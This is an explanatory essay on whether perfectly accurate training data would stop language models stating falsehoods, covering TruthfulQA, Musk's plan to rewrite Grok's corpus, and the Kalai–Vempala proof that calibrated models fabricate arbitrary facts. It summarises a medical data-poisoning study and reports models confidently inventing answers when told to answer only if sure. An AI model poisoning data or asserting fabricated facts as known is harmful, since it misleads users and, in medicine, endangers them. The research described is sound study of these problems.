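# Whether Perfectly Accurate Training Data Would Stop Language Models Asserting Falsehoods

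## What counts as accurate data and as a false assertion

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to follow the ones already written. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. All of them sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent, assured tone as truths, and researchers call such falsehoods hallucinations. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, which contains myths, mistakes and lies as well as sound information. If the models are repeating these falsehoods, training them only on accurate text might solve the problem. Whether it would depends on what counts as accurate text, and on which false statements a model could still make after such training.

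### How developers make a language model

In *pretraining*, the first of two main training stages, a developer takes a large body of text (a corpus) and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever word comes next. This lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the corpus, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. The resulting *base model* is in effect an estimate of how likely any given text is. OpenAI's plain-language article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that no statement in the corpus is labeled "true" or "false". A false sentence therefore changes the model in the same way as a true one.

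A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. *Post-training* is later training that shapes how the model answers people, including when it declines to answer. In one common method, human raters compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's account, describe the purpose of post-training as turning something like an autocomplete system into one that does not output confident falsehoods, except when asked for fiction. They say it reduces some errors that come from the corpus, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Most people only use the post-trained model, so there is another stage of training between a flaw in the corpus and any false answer they see.

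### What a hallucination is

"Hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there, and its technical meaning has shifted. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That suited translation and summarising, where the model should stick to a source text. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which tests 14 models across nine tasks, counts any fact in a summary that the original article does not support as a hallucination, even if the fact is correct.

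Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this history and argue that every definition depends on the choice of a reference world (what counts as true), the parts of that world the model can access, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. For questions about training data, the natural reference is the real world, so a *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently.

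This definition excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce, and *abstention*, a response that declines to answer. In *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call an answer truthful if it avoids "asserting a false statement", so "I don't know" passes. A model that replied "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful by that rule, so they score informativeness separately. Liu and colleagues treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and consider the hedged one checkable only when it includes a probability, such as 70%.

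Studies also differ in how they count errors. Kalai and colleagues treat a whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood, whereas Ravichander and colleagues break each response into single facts and report the share that are wrong. A biography with twenty claims, one of them wrong, is an error by the first method and 5% wrong by the second.

### What an error-free corpus is

An *error-free corpus* is training text in which every statement is true, though not every truth appears. Kalai and colleagues formalize this by dividing all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. For the study of hallucination, E contains every text with at least one falsehood. If p is the probability distribution from which the training text is drawn, the corpus is error-free when p(E) = 0, meaning that an error has no chance of appearing. Statements such as "I don't know Zdan's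 birthday" belong to V, so the corpus may contain many of them.

The condition concerns only E, so p can spread its probability over V in any way. An error-free corpus can therefore still lack things that people tend to assume when they hear "accurate".

*Completeness* is the most important of these. An encyclopaedia with no mistakes still omits the birthdays of almost everyone alive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their work in *Nature*, call such gaps inevitable when the data are not exhaustive. They grant that a perfect predictor trained on infinite error-free data would generate no falsehoods, but this requires the data to be infinite as well as accurate.

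*Repetition* is how often the corpus states a fact. Country capitals appear many times, while a private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary. Even when the corpus states both correctly, pretrained models rarely get the capitals wrong but often get the birthdays wrong.

A corpus can also be accurate but out of date. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists outdated training data and data quality as separate causes of hallucination. A model whose corpus ended in 2022 could not have learned from it that Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, even if the corpus contained no errors.

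An error-free corpus has *agreement between sources*, because true statements cannot contradict one another. But a consistent corpus can still be wrong, for example when every source repeats the same misconception. Where sources disagree, someone has to choose between them. Ravichander and colleagues concede that many facts have no single definition of established knowledge, and for each task they name one source as the truth. Some dispute remains even on questions with published evidence. Lin and colleagues gave an outside researcher 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and the researcher disagreed with their verdict on 7%. Lin and colleagues suspect that haste explains part of the disagreement. A few per cent hardly matters for ranking models, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants a corpus with no errors.

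### Hard cases

Kalai and colleagues' proof that error-free data still lead to falsehoods does not depend on where the line between V and E is drawn. They use an abstract set of errors to avoid disputes about that line. But anyone who wants to build a clean corpus, or to count how many false answers come from false sources, has to decide where to draw it.

The sensible rule is to judge a statement as its document presents it, so an error-free corpus can include novels. A story that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street is not inaccurate. Liu and colleagues use this address to show how researchers can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. If a model is given a sentence stating the address and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a researcher working on summarisation might call the answer a hallucination, while one working on general question answering would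 not. Models can also present fiction as fact. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Under this rule, the answer is false even though Asimov's stories are not.

A correctly reported false claim is much the same. Ravichander and colleagues mention conspiracy websites that falsely say Barack Obama was born in Kenya. A newspaper that writes "conspiracy websites claim that Obama was born in Kenya" is telling the truth, even though its sentence contains the false claim almost word for word. A cleaning programme that deleted the sentence would remove accurate information.

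Evidence from Penman (2026) suggests that models do not reliably keep a claim and its frame together. In *Epistemic Goggles*, he reports that a model further trained on selected documents explicitly labelled as fictional still treats their core claims as true, an effect researchers call Negation Neglect. The effect may well be weaker in an ordinary corpus, where other text often contradicts the fiction.

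A statement about software can be true when written and false later. Programmers load ready-made packages of code by name, and maintainers sometimes retire a package. When Ravichander and colleagues searched web text for package names that models had wrongly used, some of the names belonged to retired packages, so an old tutorial that used one could have been correct when it was written. A true statement in the present tense can become false unless it is dated. A corpus that doesn't date its statements can therefore be error-free only as of a particular day.

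The same search also found true text that misleads when quoted alone. Some of the names referred to a file inside one programmer's own project, some to a component of another package, and some came from programs in a different programming language. The code may have been correct in its original program, but it fails when a model puts the name into someone else's. Ravichander and colleagues list five such explanations for the packages, none of which requires the source text to have been wrong. Yet their classification groups facts that are false with a fact that "loses its original meaning" in isolation. Some of the errors they trace to incorrect data would therefore still occur if every statement in the corpus were true.

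### Three kinds of falsehood

False answers differ in what the training data contains on the topic. A *copied falsehood* is a false claim that the model repeats from its training data. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, a popular misconception.

A *misrecall* is a false claim about something that appears correctly in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues found models that named the wrong college for US senators, even though a web corpus of the kind used to train such models often contained a Wikipedia article with the right one.

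A *fabrication* is a false claim where the training data contain neither that claim nor the truth. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If the training data contained neither his real birthday nor any of those dates as his birthday, all three answers were fabrications.

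| Does the corpus state the truth? | Does it state the model's false claim? | Kind of falsehood | Possible with an error-free corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Copied falsehood | No |
| Yes | Yes | Copied falsehood or misrecall | No |
| Yes | No | Misrecall | Yes |
| No | No | Fabrication | Yes |

Obama's birthplace belongs in the row with two yeses because a large corpus contains both news reports and conspiracy websites about it. Nobody can tell from the corpus alone which of them explains a wrong answer.

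Accurate data remove copied falsehoods by definition, but the model may still answer those questions incorrectly. If a corpus contains only a false statement on some matter and the developer deletes it, the model has no information on that matter and may fabricate an answer. If the developer instead replaces the statement with the truth, the model may still misrecall it.

The distinction between misrecall and fabrication is less sharp than the table suggests, because a corpus can imply a truth without stating it. One prompt in *HALoGEN* asks about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap. Probably no document says that the two never met. Ravichander and colleagues count an invented meeting as misrecall if the corpus gives both men's dates, but a stricter reader would call it fabrication. The same problem arises in arithmetic. In an example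 from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, and possibly no web page states the right answer, 152,643. Both kinds of error can occur even with an error-free corpus, so the distinction does not affect which falsehoods accurate data could remove.

### The two positions

In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of causes and remedies, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) argue that weaknesses in training data usually show up as hallucinations, because models absorb statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. These weaknesses include cultural bias as well as false statements, and the survey also names causes in training and in use. Someone who took the narrower view that errors in the text are the main cause would expect an error-free corpus to end most hallucination.

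Kalai and colleagues accept that falsehoods in the data can cause hallucinations, but write that the phenomenon is "not purely garbage-in garbage-out", and that removing errors and adding abstentions to the corpus would not resolve most of it. They base this on a proof that models pretrained on error-free text have a minimum error rate. A minimum rate above zero does not show that most hallucinations would remain, and they calculate the minimum for birthday-like facts, which they call a stylised case.

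Both sides accept that models copy some falsehoods from their training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect real data, which contains errors, to lead models to make even more errors than their minimum. The two sides disagree about what falsehoods, if any, would remain if the data were accurate, and this dispute involves two questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether a model trained on an error-free corpus would still assert any falsehoods. Mathematics can settle this if we consider only models that estimate the distribution of language, as real base models do. This condition matters because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that only recited its error-free corpus, or that answered "I don't know" to everything, would never err.

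A proof that some falsehoods would remain after training on perfectly accurate data is compatible with 2% of them remaining or 90%. The figure for a working chatbot depends on how often people ask about things that the corpus omits or barely mentions, how post-training changes the base model's guesses, and whether one counts whole responses or single claims.

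## The case that models repeat falsehoods from their sources

In June 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, proposed to fix his chatbot, Grok, by correcting the text it learns from. The Decoder quoted his plan to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", after which xAI would retrain the model on the result. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) dates Musk's post to 20 June and quotes his reason: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data." A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular uses.

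Musk's proposal is the clearest public case of the view that models inherit their falsehoods from bad sources. As an argument, the view has four steps:

1. Training text contains many false statements.
2. Next-word training makes a model reproduce what people have written, whether or not it is true.
3. Most of the falsehoods that models state confidently match something in that text.
4. Accurate data would therefore remove most of them.

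The evidence for the first two steps is good. People dispute whether most confident falsehoods match something written. If they don't, the conclusion fails. Musk's plan also involves more than accuracy, since adding missing information would make the corpus more complete.

### Falsehoods in training text

Both sides accept that training text contains falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues, who argue that models would hallucinate even after error-free training, say that large corpora inevitably contain errors and half-truths. Developers take much of their text from the public web and filter it mostly for things other than truth. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), describes more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, including scientific writing, legal documents, source code and posts on the social network X. The company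 says that it filtered its data for quality, safety, duplicates and personal information, but a well-written myth could pass all of those filters.

### How next-word training treats a falsehood

Suppose that a fraction q of the passages answering some question give a false answer and the rest give the true one. If the model gives probability a to the false answer and 1 − a to the true one, its average cross-entropy on these passages is

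L(a) = −q log a − (1 − q) log(1 − a).

The slope of L is −q/a + (1 − q)/(1 − a), which is zero when a = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the false answer a probability equal to the share of passages that state it. If 70% of the passages are false, a model that gives the false answer a probability of 70% has a loss of about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives it 10% has a loss of about 1.64, so training raises the more truthful model's probability for the false answer towards 70%.

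The answer a user sees also depends on how the model picks its words. If it always takes the likeliest continuation, it gives the false answer whenever q is above one half and never when q is below. If it samples from its probabilities, it gives the false answer 70% of the time. Real text is more complicated, because people phrase the same claim in many ways and often say whether they believe it.

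On most questions, true statements outnumber false ones, so a model that goes with the majority will be right even if its corpus contains many falsehoods. But on some topics the false version is more common. People who write about broken mirrors usually mention seven years of bad luck, and hardly anybody records that a mirror broke and nothing else happened. On such a topic, a model repeats the falsehood because it has accurately learned what its corpus says.

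### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA around topics of this kind. They call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution, so a model that predicts the next word well will tend to give it. They contrast this with a mistake in multiplication, which a model makes because it has not learned its training data well enough. Larger models predict text better, so they should make fewer mistakes like those in multiplication but state more imitative falsehoods.

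To build the test, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them repeatedly on the largest version of GPT-3. They discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. Using what they had learned, they then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model.

Lin and colleagues put the TruthfulQA questions to several sizes of GPT-3, GPT-2, GPT-Neo/J (a variant of GPT-3 with different training data) and UnifiedQA, a model trained further to answer questions. The largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, did best and answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. Larger models in each family were generally less truthful, and the largest GPT-Neo/J was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the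 smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Larger models also did worse when Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to ready-made true and false answers, so small models don't look more truthful only because their answers are less informative. Odd wording doesn't explain the trend either, since larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3, even though the researchers had not used GPT-Neo/J to select questions.

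This is good evidence that models of that period learned common misconceptions from text, though Lin and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of answers rather than by tracing the misconceptions to documents. Some answers, such as the one that repeated Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, probably came from fiction, so a model trained on an error-free corpus could still give them.

The scores are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-3 was a base model, and developers have since relied heavily on post-training. Lin and colleagues' paper also covers models that appeared soon after the test, including Google DeepMind's Gopher, early Anthropic models and OpenAI's InstructGPT and WebGPT. These did better, but the best was still far below the human score. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate text would help more than making them larger,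 and they seem to have been right, since post-training does reduce common misconceptions. Developers can therefore suppress a copied falsehood without removing it from the corpus. If post-training works better on popular myths than on obscure details, copied falsehoods probably make up a smaller share of a current chatbot's errors than of GPT-3's.

### A small dose of medical misinformation

TruthfulQA tested existing models, whereas Alber, Yang and colleagues changed the training data in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They added false medical information to a popular training dataset, enough to make up 0.001% of its words. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests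 would have missed the problem. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, describes the added risk of medical harm as significant.

The experiment is stronger evidence than TruthfulQA that false text causes false answers, because the researchers controlled the text. It also shows that a very small amount of false text can matter, though its share of the whole corpus is probably a poor measure of that amount. If a model's answers follow the balance of what people write on a question, the relevant measure is the share of text on the same topic that is false. In a corpus of 100 billion words, 0.001% is a million words. If those are all false words about one treatment, and the corpus also contains a million accurate words about it, then half of the text about that treatment is false.

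The false text in the experiment targeted chosen medical topics, while errors on the ordinary web are more scattered, so the 4.8% figure does not measure how much everyday medical errors harm a model. A result at one dose also can't show how quickly the harm grows as the dose rises.

The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to clean a corpus. If 1% of a corpus were false and cleaning removed 99% of the false text, the remaining false text would make up 0.01% of the corpus, ten times the share that Alber and colleagues added. Whether it did any harm would depend on how much of it concerned the same few topics. Alber and colleagues' remedy was to check a model's answers against a structured store of medical knowledge. According to the review, this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers.

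AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study, states that models "must be trained on accurate information" to produce safe and accurate output. On that view accurate data are necessary, but Musk's proposal depends on the stronger claim that they would be enough to remove most falsehoods.

### Whether most falsehoods have a written source

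Neither study shows that most falsehoods are copies. Lin and colleagues believe that imitative falsehoods make up a substantial portion of the false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, but they chose questions that people commonly get wrong, so a false answer to almost every question was already in circulation. They also removed questions from the first batch that GPT-3 could reliably answer. If a chatbot gave 1,000 false answers in a month, 50 about popular myths and 950 about obscure details, TruthfulQA would resemble the 50. We could not infer from a high rate of copying among the 50 how many of the 950 were copied.

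Lin and colleagues did not collect their questions from a system in public use, so they warn that the scores could overstate or understate how truthful such a system is. They also say the test covers general knowledge shallowly and has no extremely specific topics.

On specific topics, the evidence often suggests that models are not copying their errors from sources. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. ChatGPT named a thesis on boosting and online algorithms from 2002, DeepSeek one on algebraic methods at Harvard in 2005, and Llama one on learning and playing games at MIT in 2007. Lin and colleagues argue that models with similar training text should share their imitative falsehoods. These models instead gave different titles and years, as one would expect if each had made up its own answer.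 It seems unlikely, though possible, that three separate web pages contain these three mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues also asked models how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned two or three in each of ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as seven. The models probably did not learn these wrong answers from a web page.

A false answer can match something in the corpus by coincidence. A model guessing someone's birthday has only 366 dates to choose from, so if some website gives the wrong date, the guess will occasionally match it. The third step supports the conclusion only if it means that models make most of their false claims *because* the corpus contains them. Searching the corpus for a false claim, as Ravichander and colleagues did for invented software packages, can find a possible source, but showing that the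 model relied on it takes further evidence.

People who blame the training data often blame other problems in it besides false statements. Lamba and colleagues give the example of models that respond to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne. The cause is an excess of Western text, and every sentence in that text could be true. They also mention that GPT-3 invented fluent prescriptions when given incomplete clinical notes. One possible reason they list is gaps in the data, which deleting errors wouldn't fill.

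### Rewriting the corpus

Even if models copied most of their falsehoods from their training data, someone would still have to find those falsehoods in the data. Ten trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person around 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. In practice a model has to do most of the checking, and Musk chose Grok for this.

Grok, however, learned from the same uncorrected text. On the question where 70% of passages give the false answer, a model that had learned its corpus perfectly would rate that answer as more likely. If it edited on that basis, it would change the 30% of passages that were right, and the next model's training data would contain only the false answer. Where most passages are true, the same editing would remove errors, but a model that follows the majority would mostly have been right on those questions anyway.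 Anyone who believes that models simply repeat their sources should therefore be less willing to trust a model to correct those sources.

Musk's proposal partly allows for this, since he said the new Grok would have "advanced reasoning". A model that can spot contradictions, weigh evidence or consult outside sources could do better than follow the majority. Reasoning helps much less with an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday, which doesn't follow from anything else. The plan to add missing information is also risky, because if the model fabricates some of the additions, its successor will learn them as facts.

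Whoever runs the rewriting also influences what counts as an error. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions to make it ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said the employee did not have permission to make it.

By September 2025 Musk was saying that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia article, work out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrite it (Fortune, 2025). The following month xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia with just under 900,000 articles in its first version. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the company said that Grok would do all the fact-checking, although Grok had shared antisemitic tropes and praise for Hitler earlier that year.

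Grokipedia is the closest thing to a rewritten corpus that xAI has made public, but an encyclopaedia is a tiny part of a model's training data, and xAI has not said that it retrained Grok on a corrected version of the rest. The company's 2026 summary of Grok's training content describes mainly public internet data, with some text that its own models generated for purposes such as reasoning, coding and languages where good data are scarce. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes a similar mixture. Neither document mentions a rewritten or error-corrected corpus, though the "internally generated data" in either could include one.

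Musk has since described a smaller data-cleaning effort. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, he said in posts on 10 November 2026 that engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the supervised fine-tuning data for the unreleased Grok 4.8. Supervised fine-tuning is a part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers, so this work did not change the corpus.

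The model card also includes SpaceXAI's own measure of hallucination, the rate at which a model makes unsupported or fabricated claims when answering requests for information. Grok 4.5 scored 0.98% and Grok 4.6 scored 1.7%. SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, so if the increase is more than chance, it came from the later training, not from the corpus both models share.

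## The proof that error-free data still leads to fabrication

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, even if every training document is true. It will do so at a rate of at least roughly the *once-seen rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. For such facts, this contradicts the idea behind Musk's plan, that a model trained on a corrected corpus would have little left to get wrong. Kalai, Vempala and colleagues later built a more general proof that also covers questions and "I don't know" answers.

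### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala begin with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People often post sentences like this, so a phone keyboard works better if its language model predicts them well and suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if the same model writes a post of its own, it has to fill in a person, a restaurant and a day, and nearly all the possible combinations never happened. A model that avoided such posts would predict text less accurately, because real people write them.

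The argument does not apply to facts that follow a rule. Perhaps nobody has ever written down that 572 is less than 120,523, but a model can get this right by learning how to compare numbers. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

The proof uses *calibration* to define what it means to predict text well. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In the proof, a language model is calibrated if the factual statements that it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that probability on average. Different wordings of the same fact count as one statement. Trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish.

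In its simplest form, their result holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ plausible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that all these facts are true, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, after training, every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true.

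For posts about lunch, the false possibilities so outnumber the true ones that the third term is almost zero. With a once-seen rate of 20% and a million documents, the model would hallucinate at a rate of at least 19.3% minus its miscalibration. But each person has only 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so the third term for birthdays is 300/364, or 82%, and the formula gives a number below zero. The 2024 theorem therefore sets no minimum hallucination rate for birthdays, the most familiar example of an arbitrary fact.

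### Turning writing into a yes-or-no test

Kalai and colleagues solved this problem by comparing the task of writing a valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. Roughly speaking, writing is at least as hard, because a writer has to avoid every invalid text. So if a model can't recognise errors of some kind, we should expect it to make them.

The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. An examiner tosses a coin before each question. On heads, she draws a text from p, the distribution that supplies the training data and contains only valid texts. On tails, she picks one of the plausible errors in E, all with equal probability. The test-taker labels the text valid or invalid. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of wrong labels, which is half on average for someone who guesses.

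A base model needs no extra training for this test because it already assigns a probability p̂(x) to every text x. The test labels x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Each error would have probability 1/|E| if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The proof uses the test only to connect the two tasks, so nobody has to run it.

If the training distribution contains no errors, then for any base model

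err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side, err, is the probability that a text the model generates contains an error. |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. To define δ, let A be the set of texts that the model labels valid. Then δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to A and the share of real text that belongs to A:

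δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

Suppose the only texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model has no information about her. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. Only the label for the true date is wrong, but that date makes up half the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 1/2. Since no date is above the threshold, A is empty and δ is zero. The formula then gives a generation error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

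Now suppose the model gives one wrong date a probability of 1. Real text never contains that answer, so δ is 1 and the right side of the formula falls to zero. A large δ can therefore remove the guarantee of errors even when the model is wrong every time.

The formula also sets no minimum for errors that are easy to recognise. A model that has learned English gives "Greatings. How kan eye help?" a very low probability, so it passes the test on spelling. In practice, such models rarely misspell words.

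### Why the inequality holds

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. A is the set above it, and B is everything else.

In A, the only mistakes on the test are errors that the model labels valid. The examiner picks an error half the time and chooses it uniformly from the |E| possible errors, so each error in A adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. By the definition of A, the model generates each of these errors with probability greater than 1/|E|. The probability that the model generates an error from A is therefore at least twice the misclassification rate from A.

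In B, the only mistakes are valid texts that the model labels invalid. The examiner draws from real text half the time, so twice this part of the misclassification rate is p(B), the share of real text that falls in B. The model's own total probability on B is within δ of p(B), because both distributions add up to 1 and the gap on A is δ. B contains at most |V| valid texts, each with probability at most 1/|E| under the model, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the model's probability on B, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, is on errors. Adding the parts for A and B gives the inequality.

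The second part explains the tuna sandwich example. Real text contains many true statements that the model can't tell apart from false ones. A calibrated model has to give statements of this kind about as much total probability as they have in real text. Since it can't pick out the true ones, most of that probability goes to false ones.

The argument does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on the design of the neural network. Kalai and colleagues also extend it to prompts, with V and E as the sets of valid and erroneous responses to each prompt. The formula then uses the largest number of valid responses and the smallest number of errors for any prompt, which makes it weak when there are few wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one, so the |V|/|E| term cancels the rest of the formula. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

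The inequality applies to any falsehood that is hard to recognise. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a secure cipher. A corpus could contain thousands of coded messages, each with its correct decryption. Without the key, no practical method can tell a right decryption of a new message from a wrong one, so a calibrated model trained on such data will get almost all new decryptions wrong. The inequality also applies when a model is badly suited to a task, such as counting letters, even though the data may well contain what the model needs.

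### Why pretraining produces calibration

The inequality is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes it small, because a model with a large δ could easily reduce its cross-entropy.

Suppose that 70% of real text belongs to A, but the model gives A a total probability of only 60%. We could multiply the model's probability for each text in A by some number s, and then rescale everything to add up to 1. This changes the cross-entropy by

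−0.7 ln s + ln(0.6s + 0.4)

At s = 1, before any rescaling, the slope of this expression is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, which has size δ. The cross-entropy falls until s is about 1.56, where the model gives A a probability of 70%. In general the slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), so whenever δ is not zero, some small rescaling would improve the model. If the model is flexible enough to be rescaled this way, and training has reached a point where no small change helps, δ must be zero.

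The argument has two weaknesses. One is that the improvement can be slight. In the example, correcting a ten-point gap lowers the cross-entropy by only about 0.02 per text, while the total for a long document can run to hundreds. Kalai and Vempala describe an extreme case, a model that outputs only "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like a normal language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its cross-entropy exceeds the normal model's by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits. A low cross-entropy therefore doesn't guarantee hallucination. The proof works only if training finds the small improvements as well as the big ones.

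The argument also uses a cross-entropy averaged over everything the source might produce, while a developer has only a finite sample. A model that recites its training documents at random, in proportion to how often they appear, avoids errors and still has the lowest possible cross-entropy on those documents. It fails completely on new text because it gives anything it has not seen a probability of zero. Developers test models on text held back from training, which would expose a base model that recites its corpus, but the argument still depends on training that carries over to new text.

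Measurements support the claim for base models. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after further training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered directly instead of reasoning first. Post-training often worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, found calibration error 13.1% higher on average after tuning. These tests don't measure δ directly, but they require confidence to match accuracy at many levels instead of at a single threshold, so a model that does well on them probably has a small δ too.

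### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

To turn the inequality into a number for arbitrary facts, we need to know how often the model will face a fact that its training data never stated. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from that data alone, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

A collection of ten obituaries might include four about the same statesman, two about the same actress, and one each about four other people. Turing's estimate of the probability that the next obituary will be about someone not in the collection is the fraction of the ten whose subject appears exactly once, which here is 4/10, or 40%.

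One can see why by removing each obituary in turn and checking whether the other nine mention that person. They do for the statesman and the actress, but not for the four people who appear once. So four of the ten obituaries are about someone the others don't mention, and the next obituary should have about a four in ten chance of being about someone new.

Turing estimated what statisticians call the *missing mass*, the probability that the next example is something the sample does not contain. The estimate is very rough with ten obituaries, but with a million examples it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth in at least 99% of samples.

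The people who appear once are therefore evidence about people who do not appear at all. A once-seen rate of 20% means that about 20% of the time, new text from the same source would state a fact that the corpus lacks. It doesn't mean that the model will get the once-seen facts wrong, since a model with a good memory could recall all of them.

A larger corpus does not always lower this rate, because it repeats some facts that had appeared only once but also adds new people and events. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, a constant fraction appears exactly once even as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which makes repetition rarer. The rate varies greatly between kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest it might be half for posts about lunch and very low for the titles of academic papers,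 which authors and indexes list in several places.

### The theorem for arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues then define an idealised world of arbitrary facts. Each question, such as a particular person's birthday, has a fixed set of possible answers. All the answers are equally likely to be correct, and the correct answer to one question is independent of the others. Whenever a question appears in the source text, the response is either the correct answer or "I don't know", each with a fixed probability. Some questions can appear far more often than others.

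In this world, whatever method a developer uses to train a model on N examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ once-seen rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". This is Theorem 3 in the *Nature* version, and Kalai and colleagues give the full proof in its supplement.

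The main step shows that the classifier can do no better than chance on people whose birthdays the data never state. Training can't depend on these birthdays, so we can imagine that chance picks them after training has finished. Suppose the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for one such person. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365, and it accepts a random wrong date with probability k/365. Each case makes up half the test, so the chance of a mistake is

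½(1 − k/365) + ½(k/365) = ½

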